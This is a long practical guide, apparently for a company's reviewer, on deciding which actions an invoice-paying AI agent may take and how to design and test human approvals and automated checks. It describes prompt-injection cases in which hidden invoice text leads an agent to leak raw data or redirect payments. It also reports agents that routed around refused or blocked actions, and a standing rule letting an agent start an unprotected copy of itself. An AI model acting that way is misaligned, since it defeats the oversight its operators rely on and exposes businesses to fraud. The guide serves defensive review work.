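The wholesaler needs an outsider's cooperation to undo any action that sends money, data or a promise outside the organisation. Emailing a supplier to agree to its new prices is one such action because it makes a promise, even though the email contains no secrets.

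A rule is usually better than a person for any check the rule can perform, such as when the payment service matches a payment to an approved order.

The last question is easy to forget. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices and is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

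Prompts that show a command have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. If the vendor can't show these details, the approval is a formality and the buyer should rely on a different control.

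### From the answers to an outcome

The answers lead to one of seven outcomes: allow, allow with a cap, delay with undo, automated check, one approver, two approvers, or forbid. The reviewer can work down this list and stop at the first line that fits:

1. The job doesn't need the action. **Forbid it**, preferably by removing the permission.
2. It stays inside the organisation, and staff could cheaply undo it and its consequences. **Allow it.**
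3. A fixed rule or limit would keep the harm tolerable. **Allow it with a cap.**
4. The harm starts only when the action takes effect, and someone will look before then. **Delay it, with a way to cancel.**
5. Spotting a bad request takes some judgement, but the company could live with an occasional mistake. **Use an automated check**, which is a program, often a second model, that allows or blocks the action before it runs.
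6. A mistake would be expensive, and a person could recognise one. **Require one approver**, or **two approvers** if a single careless or dishonest person could do damage that the company couldn't absorb.
7. A mistake would be expensive, and nobody could recognise one from the request. **Forbid it** until the vendor redesigns the request.

For the invented invoice agent, this gives:

| Action | Outcome | Reason |
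|---|---|---|
| Search the contracts of the supplier whose invoice it is processing | Allow | It changes nothing, and other suppliers' contracts are out of reach |
| Pay €10,000 or less | Allow with a cap | The payment service enforces the daily caps |
| Email an address on the approved list | Delay with undo | A clerk can cancel the message for 30 minutes |
| Change a supplier's payment terms | Automated check | A second model compares the new terms with the contract, and staff can correct a mistake |
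| Pay more than €10,000 | One approver | A single wrong payment would hurt |
| Change bank details or add a supplier | One approver | A false account would receive every later payment |
| Pay more than €100,000 | Two approvers | One person's mistake would cost too much |
| Email any other address, or delete logs | Forbid | The job doesn't need it |

Delaying an action is useful only if someone reviews it during the delay. If messages wait in the outbox for half an hour and no clerk checks them, the contracts still leak.

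OpenAI says advisory checks, such as a review by a second model, should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. An invoice that misled the first model may also mislead the second. That risk seems acceptable for payment terms but not for bank details.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simpler version of this sorting, in which a system applies its "deny" rules, then its "allow" rules, and sends everything else to a person. The wholesaler should copy that last step so that any unclassified action an update gives the agent waits for a person instead of running. The paper also warns against sorting actions too finely, because someone has to maintain the categories. Eight rows are probably plenty for six tools.

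Someone at the wholesaler has to make these choices before the agent starts, but people tend to avoid doing so. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) could write four standing rules for an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these participants set most of the rules to "ask", which left the decisions for later.

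### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

In their guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records. They also want organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

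Taken literally, a requirement to approve network egress would cover every email the invoice agent sends and probably every payment. It is more workable for a person to approve each new destination and for network controls to block any that haven't been approved. The wholesaler's list of approved email addresses works this way if a person approves each addition.

The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well for high stakes. The extra agents may catch random errors, but three agents that share a model and read the same false invoice could easily make the same mistake. An agent that sees only the order and the proposed payment would give a better second opinion, because it never reads the invoice's hidden text.

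The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. Some products instead let the model ask for help when it is unsure. That is fine as an addition, since extra questions do little harm, but hidden text that can get an agent to make a payment can probably also get it to treat the payment as routine.

Under the guidance, organisations should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it sets no thresholds in euros or any other unit. The five questions above leave out likelihood because a buyer can seldom estimate how often an attacker will succeed. The wholesaler can count honest mistakes, so likelihood is worth adding for those.

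### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
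- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't create a general duty to have a person approve each action. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. This requirement doesn't apply to uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

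A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because of product law. The high-risk purposes are the uses that Annex III lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Product law applies to systems in products that Annex I covers, where EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* gives toys and medical devices as examples.

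This summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates when Article 14 starts to apply to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must generally comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

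Paying suppliers isn't in any of the eight areas, so Article 14 probably won't apply to the invoice agent. It could apply if the wholesaler bought a similar agent to screen job applicants. Adding an approver wouldn't take that agent out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission looks at a system's intended purpose and makes no exception for human involvement.

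*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, arguing that this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right for approvals, because the vendor can use the manual to warn about over-reliance, but the wholesaler decides whether the approver gets eight requests a day or 480.

### What makes an approval point real

A button marked "Approve" proves very little if only the vendor's harness enforces it, as with the invoice agent's changes to bank details. Here is how a sound version would handle such a change:

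1. The agent submits the new account number. The accounting system saves it as pending and keeps using the old one.
2. The system notifies the approver, who logs in with an account that the agent can't use.
3. The screen shows the old number, the new number and the invoice that prompted the change.
4. The approver phones the supplier and then agrees or refuses.
5. The system applies exactly the change it saved. If even one digit has changed since the approver saw it, the approval no longer counts.
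6. If nobody answers within 48 hours, the request expires and the old account stays in use.
7. The system records the values, the approver, the time and the decision in a log that the agent can't edit.

The control must be outside the model and, ideally, outside the harness. The payment service's emailed approval links also need replacing because, although the agent can no longer open the finance manager's mailbox, the links would still work for anyone else who got into it.

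An approval must also cover one exact action. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer the tool, file and recipient as a trusted monitor recorded them, rather than as the agent paraphrased them, and checking again if the details change after review. An agent that has read a malicious invoice may be misled by it and describe a fraudulent change as a routine update.

The approver should also take the supplier's phone number from a list that the agent can't change. If the number comes from the supplier's record, which the agent can edit, hidden text could lead the agent to change the number first and the bank details a week later. The approver would then call the fraudster, who would confirm the new details.

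The approver needs enough authority to refuse and enough time to think. A junior clerk whose bonus depends on clearing the queue by Friday has neither. There should also be a deputy, because a system that won't pay large invoices without approval will stop paying them when the finance manager is on holiday. That is annoying, but paying them automatically would be worse, because someone would soon learn to send false invoices while the manager was away. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person by default when a situation is uncertain.

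The review should also consider what an agent might do after a refusal. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of a coding agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but carried on by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. The invoice agent could similarly create a new supplier with the account number the approver has just rejected. The accounting system should therefore block the rejected number everywhere, not only in the original request.

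The reviewer can test most of this in an hour on the test copy. They approve a change and then alter one digit, try to use the same approval twice, try to approve a request with the agent's own credential, and leave another request unanswered for two days. None of these tests should change a bank account.

### Approving a plan or approving each step

An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan before it starts, or of each step before it takes it. Approving a plan takes one decision and lets the approver judge the purpose of the work. For the invoice agent, the plan might be to read today's invoices, match them to orders and pay those that match. The finance manager could sensibly agree to this, but the plan contains no amounts or account numbers, because the agent hasn't read the invoices yet. Once it has, something in one of them may lead it to depart from the plan.

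Approving a plan is therefore much more useful if software makes the agent follow it. CaMeL does roughly this by locking the program before any invoice text can influence it. An ordinary agent can depart from the plan after a person approves it.

Step-by-step approval lets the approver see the real account number, but the approver may miss how several harmless-looking steps fit together, as with the auditor's report.csv. It also interrupts people far more often.

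*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that current agents typically run from start to finish, and users inspect only the final result. Checking at the end is reasonable for a draft report, but it is too late to stop a payment. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, partly because an early error can otherwise spread and force a restart.

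Accounts departments already have a decent compromise, the payment run. The agent prepares the day's payments, and a person is interrupted only once, to approve a list showing the exact amount and account for each. But a single false payment of €9,900 is easy to miss among 90 genuine ones, so the caps should stay in place alongside the payment run. The list should also put payments to new accounts at the top.

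For the invoice agent, it makes sense to set rules for the routine plan once and ask a person about individual steps only when they are consequential. If the agent needs to go beyond those rules for one job, OpenAI recommends giving it time-limited permission rather than permanently extending its authority, and reassessing the task once it has gone beyond them.

Neither kind of approval undoes an agent's reading of sensitive data, as in OpenAI's example of the drafted customer replies. Even if a clerk refuses to send an email that quotes a confidential contract, the terms may stay in the vendor's logs and the agent's notes. If the reading itself is the concern, access has to be limited or approved before the agent reads the data.

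### How much work approvals create

The invoice agent makes about 10,000 tool calls a month. The table is based on an assumed 33 seconds per decision, the median in the laboratory study by Hossain and colleagues. The volunteers in that study weren't approving their own company's payments.

| What a person approves | Decisions a month | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 10,000 | 92 hours |
| Every payment | 2,000 | 18 hours |
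| Payments above €10,000, bank-detail changes and new suppliers | 170 | 1.6 hours |

Approving every action would take one employee more than half a working month, mostly spent on mailbox searches. The 170 decisions come to about eight per working day. Second approvals for the few payments above €100,000 would add only minutes.

The 1.6 hours is too low because it allows 33 seconds for each approval, and phoning a supplier takes longer. If each of the 50 bank-detail changes and new suppliers takes ten minutes, those alone take 8.3 hours, and the monthly total rises to about 9.4 hours. That is still about a tenth of the time needed to approve every tool call. The phone calls would probably also prevent more fraud than approving the other 9,950 tool calls combined.

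### The case for more approvals and the case for fewer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that better models won't remove the need for people. Some requests are ambiguous because the agent lacks information only the user has, such as whether the company still wants a subscription. Using one language model to guard another is also circular if an attacker can mislead both. The paper notes that 15 of the 21 commercial systems it examined ask for approval while the agent runs, though this doesn't show that the practice works.

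Approvals also take little staff time relative to the losses they could prevent. The wholesaler's approver handles eight requests a day and has time for more. With a fixed threshold, an attacker can know exactly which amounts nobody reviews.

The main argument for requiring fewer approvals is that frequent requests make people less attentive. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some users switch the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports examined. An unnecessary request therefore not only takes 33 seconds but also makes people more likely to approve the next one without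 checking it.

These are mostly coding tools, which request approval far more often than a well-configured invoice agent would. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares approval fatigue with early browser warnings about unsafe sites, which most people ignored. Designers simplified the warnings, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic, and people then took much more notice. The paper recommends the same approach for agents, with low-risk actions running automatically and people seeing only the risky ones.

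That is close to the arrangement in the wholesaler's table. On balance, the case for fewer approvals is stronger, as long as enforced limits cover the actions people no longer review. Random sampling can address the argument about thresholds with little extra work. If the payment service holds a random 5% of the 1,880 smaller payments for approval, that adds 94 decisions a month, which take less than an hour in total. If a fraudster then sends 15 payments of €9,900, there is about a 54% chance (1 − 0.95^15) that a person will review at least one of them.

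The wholesaler should also disable any "always allow" button, or at least make its effect expire. Permissions tend to grow, and only two of those 21 commercial systems let users reduce them. Some newer products learn from past decisions what to approve automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a real preference. If an approver has agreed to 500 requests in a row, nobody can tell from the log whether all 500 were good or the approver had stopped reading them.

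## How to test whether approvals catch dangerous actions

The most direct way to test whether an approver still reads requests is to plant a request they should refuse. Repeating this test gives a catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that a person or an automated check blocks. Researchers have measured catch rates for both, mostly with coding agents, and the results for people are poor.

### People and an automated check on the same commands

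Anthropic published the largest test in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

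The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, but those who saw it after 50 or more prompts blocked it only about 5% of the time. The automated check's rate stayed about the same throughout.

Approval fatigue probably explains much of the fall from 17% to 5%. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue within a session can't explain why fresh testers missed five out of six commands. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may have stopped reading such prompts long before they joined the study.

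Anthropic's usage data suggest that what people are asked to approve matters too. Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most permission requests are harmless, so the 97% isn't alarming by itself, and people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. Still, users seem much more willing to reject a plan, which describes a purpose in ordinary language, than a line of code. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most of the 15 systems that request approval while the agent runs do so for single commands or calls.

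Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In an earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent even more freedom.

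### What a person adds to the check

Anthropic reported that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the check allowed. People blocked 143 commands in total, so people and the check both blocked 143 − 6 = 137. There were 1,053 commands in all, which leaves 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110 that neither blocked.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
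| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone lets 116 dangerous commands through. Requiring a person's approval as well would have cut this only to 110, and would have interrupted everyone dozens of times. Human approval alone would have let 910 through, and adding the check would have cut that to 110.

People were also less likely to catch the commands that the check missed, which is where the company would need them most. They caught 6 of those 116 commands, but would have caught about 16 at the 13.6% rate they managed on everything else. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a vendor shouldn't estimate the combined strength of two safeguards by multiplying their miss rates.

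The testers had little information besides the text of the command. The invented wholesaler's approver can phone a supplier about its new bank account and get evidence that neither the agent nor any automated check has. For each approval point, the reviewer can ask what information is available to the approver but not to an automated check. If there is none, a check will probably do the job better and more cheaply.

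### The limits of Anthropic's study

Anthropic sells the product it tested, chose the dangerous commands and benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The testers worked on an artificial codebase and had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. The sample is large enough that the true rate for testers like these is probably between 12% and 16%. But they were all doing coding work, and a finance manager checking a bank account might do much better or, less plausibly, worse.

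Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

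Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on), even though it has just reported a human catch rate of 13.6%. The advice makes sense if people pay far more attention when examining one important change than when answering a sixtieth prompt. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Automated checks on harder cases

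An obviously dangerous command is an easy case for an automated check. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of the same check in April, using tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left vague how much the agent could change to achieve it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for OpenAI's Auto-review.

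| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the check | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues: vague limits, only actions the check examined | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues: vague limits, all actions | 81.0% |

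Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different tasks, and Anthropic has strengthened the check since April. Even so, the range from 7% to 81% shows that a catch rate means little unless the vendor also describes the test cases. Small samples also make the rates imprecise. With only 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

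Anthropic found that in most of the cases its check missed, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The invoice agent could have the same problem if a model wrongly treats an instruction to process today's invoices as authorisation for a new bank account.

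Some of the misses in the study by Ji and colleagues occurred because the action never went through the check. Auto mode let the agent edit files inside the project without checking the edits, and such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the agent lacked the command it expected to use, it often got the same effect by editing a file. The invoice vendor could leave a similar gap by checking payments but not changes to supplier records. A good question for any vendor is which actions its automated check doesn't cover.

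The check also blocks some harmless actions. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, about 40 of the invoice agent's 10,000 monthly tool calls would be wrongly blocked. Ji and colleagues measured 31.9% on their vague tasks. A wrong block usually does little harm because the agent tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A reviewer should find out whether the user would know that the agent has just had several actions blocked.

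In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review examined the other 720, each of which would have interrupted someone approving by hand, and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it doesn't guarantee security.

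A customer may have an automated check without having chosen it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code starts in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283. A company whose procedures require a person to approve each command should check its settings, where an administrator can lock the mode.

### What the approval screen shows

People do better when the screen gives them more to work with. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, or 960 in all. Half of the requests were malicious. Each group of 20 volunteers used a different screen:

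| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

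Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The summary's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary group was about five seconds faster, which is a modest reason to use summaries even if they prevent no extra mistakes.

In the example of the auditor who should receive only totals, the approver reads in the summary that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send them to the auditor. The summary doesn't label the request as a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the user's instructions. Hossain and colleagues based this screen on four principles: repeat the user's restriction word for word, show the exact action, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and link each claim to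 evidence.

For a change of bank details, the screen already shows the account numbers and invoice. The wholesaler could add the rule that suppliers must confirm changes by phone, and a statement that the next six payments, about €7,200, would go to an account the company has never paid. Salerno and colleagues would also show whether anyone can undo the action and how.

The summary did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. A confident but wrong summary might mislead people, but the researchers haven't tested this yet. People also refused more legitimate requests with the better screens. At the rates in the table, switching from the plainest screen to the summary would raise the wholesaler's false refusals from about 14 to 24 a month out of 170, and each one would delay a supplier's payment.

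Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's study. The tasks and people differed, but the frequency of attacks probably explains much of the difference. Volunteers who see a malicious request every other time soon learn to look for them, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that professionals who rarely see violations may behave differently. A vendor's demonstration with several attacks in a row will therefore tend to make its approval screen look more effective than it is.

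The researchers also let their monitoring software block actions without human approval. In simulated attacks on two small models, with 120 runs each, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. The monitor had a complete record of each agent's actions, which a real company may not have.

### Whether fewer requests make people more careful

Sending a reviewer fewer requests should leave more attention for each one. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 coding-agent actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. A program scores each action for risk, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Turan assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every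 dangerous action among the first 25 requests but has a 60% chance of catching one at the 45th.

| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything | Dangerous actions that get through at the best setting | Share of actions sent at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

At a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending about two-thirds lets 42% through. In the second case, the program wrongly allows some dangerous actions itself, but the reviewer is less tired and misses fewer of those that it sends on.

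Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue rather than measuring it in people. The result follows largely from that assumption, since a reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing everything. The starting point is also generous, given that Anthropic's testers caught only about a sixth of the dangerous commands early in a session. The simulation is a good reason to measure an approver's performance under different workloads, but it doesn't justify using 25 requests or 64% as a target.

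A study with real people had less encouraging results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an automated check handled some actions and passed the rest to the user. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

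| | Approved every action | Automated check | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of the excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of requests for excessive actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 excessive actions went ahead. They approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Writing the rules also didn't reliably save time overall.

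In the group with an automated check, the check flagged all seven excessive actions for every participant, and people then approved nearly half of them. Anthropic's check instead blocks the action itself. When a vendor says its check catches 95% of dangerous actions, the buyer should find out whether "catches" means blocking them or asking a user about them.

Fewer requests clearly didn't make these participants stricter. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the rule-writers, because they saw requests only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask". Many of the excessive actions were also fairly mild, and no real money was at stake. But participants in all three groups reported similarly high control over the agent, so asking approvers whether they feel in control is a poor way to test an approval point.

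Asking approvers how carefully they read permission requests isn't much better. In the October 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of software practitioners said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. About three-quarters said they take more care when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. The two studies show that a company can't rely on self-reports, but they don't show that anyone was lying, because Anthropic's testers were different people.

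### A test with planted requests

The wholesaler can measure its own approver with dummy requests. This version tests approvals of bank-detail changes, new suppliers and large payments:

1. The finance director agrees to the test in writing. Approvers know that tests will happen, but not when.
2. Two people in finance independently decide how an approver should respond to each dummy, and drop any they disagree about. In Turan's study, three language models playing different reviewers labelled the same 125 actions, and one considered 87 of them safe while another considered only 45 safe.
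3. An engineer gives each dummy a mark that the approver can't see. The accounting system and payment service discard anything with that mark, even after approval. The engineer tries this on the test copy first.
4. The dummies vary in difficulty. One might be a new account in an unexpected country, and another a payment of €48,000 against an order for €4,800. For changes of bank details, a colleague answers the phone number on file and tells the approver that the supplier hasn't changed its account.
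5. The tester spreads 20 dummies over three months, half of them early in the approver's shift and half late, including some at month end.
6. For each dummy, the tester records the decision, the time it took and whether the approver phoned. The tester also counts false refusals among the genuine requests.
7. If the product has an automated check, the same dummies go through it separately, so that the wholesaler can fill in a table like the one for Anthropic's study.

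The approver handles about 510 genuine requests in three months, so adding 20 dummies over that period would make roughly one request in 27 a dummy. Planting all 20 in a week would be quicker, but the approver would soon expect them and catch more than usual. The results shouldn't affect anyone's pay or appraisal, because an approver who fears being caught out can score perfectly by refusing everything. Counting the genuine requests wrongly refused helps to reveal this.

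### How much twenty requests can prove

Suppose the invented wholesaler's approver refuses 18 of the 20 dummies. The measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. An approver with a true catch rate of only 70% would still refuse at least 18 about 4% of the time. Even if the approver refused all 20, the interval would extend down to about 84%.

The interval narrows slowly as the test grows. Catching 180 of 200 dummies would give an interval of about 85% to 93%, but the wholesaler would need two and a half years to plant 200 at the same pace. For most companies, 20 dummies are enough to identify an approver who misses half of them, but too few to distinguish a good approver from an excellent one.

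Comparing early and late requests is harder still. If both misses came in the late half, that would be only weak evidence of fatigue, because two misses placed at random among the 20 dummy requests would both land there about 24% of the time (10/20 × 9/19). To reliably detect a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's study, a tester would need about 100 dummy requests in each half.

Decision times can reveal a problem sooner because they are recorded for every genuine request. In the invented test, the approver normally spends about ten minutes on a change of bank details, including the phone call. The approver accepted each of the two missed dummies in less than 15 seconds, both on the last afternoon of the month. The wholesaler can search its log for genuine changes approved that quickly and phone those suppliers immediately.

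Whether 90% is good enough depends on what else limits the loss. If the approver accepts a false account, the payment service still caps unapproved payments to new accounts at €20,000 a day. Payments that people approve have no such cap. The wholesaler requires two approvers for those above €100,000, but two people who each catch 90% will together miss more than 1% if the same requests fool both. The second approver shouldn't see the first one's decision, because they may not read the request carefully if they know a colleague has already approved it.

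### Signs of a failing approval point

A reviewer can look for most of these signs in the logs before planting anything:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals take less time than the required checks | The approver has stopped phoning or reading | Make the approver record whom they spoke to, and compare a sample with the phone log |
| Approvals come in rapid bursts, often late in the day | Requests pile up, or one person has too many | Bring in the deputy at busy times and stop low-value requests |
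| "Always allow" rules accumulate | Too many requests are harmless | Make the rules expire and replace the requests with caps or an automated check |
| The approver can't explain a recent decision | The screen shows a command or a label, not its effect | Show the old value, the new value and the consequence |
| The approver misses one kind of dummy repeatedly | They lack the knowledge or evidence to judge it | Train them, give the decision to someone else or forbid the action |
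| Genuine requests are often refused | The rules are unclear, or the approver fears blame | Go through the refusals together and rewrite the rules |

A careful approver who receives good requests will also have a high approval rate, so a high rate isn't on the list. OpenAI's Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it examines. Trębacz and colleagues also track how often users overrule Auto-review, how long it takes and which commands it keeps flagging. The wholesaler could collect the same figures for its own approvals.

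Standing approval rules are worth reading closely, because users often write them in a hurry. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of users had rules allowing every command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything. One settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself with the protections switched off.

Some products can reduce the number of decisions users face by making changes provisional. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of its 290 reports of misused files. In 31 of them, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. The researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. Before then, it asks only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid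 the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents did as well as before, with fewer interruptions.

The wholesaler could treat supplier records the same way, by keeping the agent's edits pending until one review at the end of the day. This wouldn't help with an email that has already been sent. It also makes more depend on a single decision, so the dummies should go into that review as well.

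If the approver still misses several dummy requests after these repairs, the wholesaler should stop counting the approval as a control when it estimates the possible loss. For changes of bank details, that would mean removing the agent's permission to make them. A clerk would instead phone the supplier and type in the new account number, about 40 times a month.

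## How to set conditions, write the contract and review again after changes

The invented wholesaler's reviewer now has a long list of findings about the invoice agent. The vendor has already fixed some, such as the finance manager's borrowed login. Others may never be resolved, such as the unknown origin of the fine-tuning data. The finance director mostly wants to know whether the company can use the product.

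### Four possible decisions

- **Approve** if the evidence supports every control the decision depends on, and the business can live with the harm that remains.
- **Approve with conditions** if someone can close the gaps by a known date and a temporary limit contains the harm until then.
- **Allow a limited trial** if nobody can judge the product yet but a few weeks of restricted use would help.
- **Refuse** if a serious harm remains that no limit under the buyer's control can contain.

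Trials are easy to misuse because a product is hard to withdraw once staff rely on it. In a sensible trial, the invoice agent would prepare payments for 300 invoices that clerks also process by hand. Before the trial starts, the wholesaler would set an end date and decide what counts as failure, for example a single payment prepared for the wrong account. Even if the agent made no errors on the 300 invoices, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, or 20 invoices a month, so the wholesaler would still need its payment caps.

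The reviewer recommends a decision, but the person accountable for a loss should make it. At the wholesaler, that is the finance director.

### The one-page result

Each finding needs one owner, a deadline and a test that shows the problem has gone. An action such as "Improve approval controls" can stay open for years because nobody can tell when it is finished. A vendor's email saying the problem is fixed is only an assertion, the weakest grade of evidence, so the buyer should run the test or watch someone else run it. Whoever made the fix shouldn't test it.

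Each deadline should also have a consequence. If the vendor misses a deadline after launch, for example, the agent could go back to preparing payments without releasing them. The buyer loses leverage once the product is in daily use, so any condition that guards against a large loss should be met before launch.

This is the invented result for the invoice agent:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Invoice agent, release 4.2, with system prompt version 31 |
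| Decision | Approve with conditions |
| Responsible people | The finance director made the decision; the finance manager owns the agent |
| The agent may | Read the accounts mailbox, search the current supplier's contracts, propose supplier changes, pay up to €10,000 within the daily caps, and email approved addresses |
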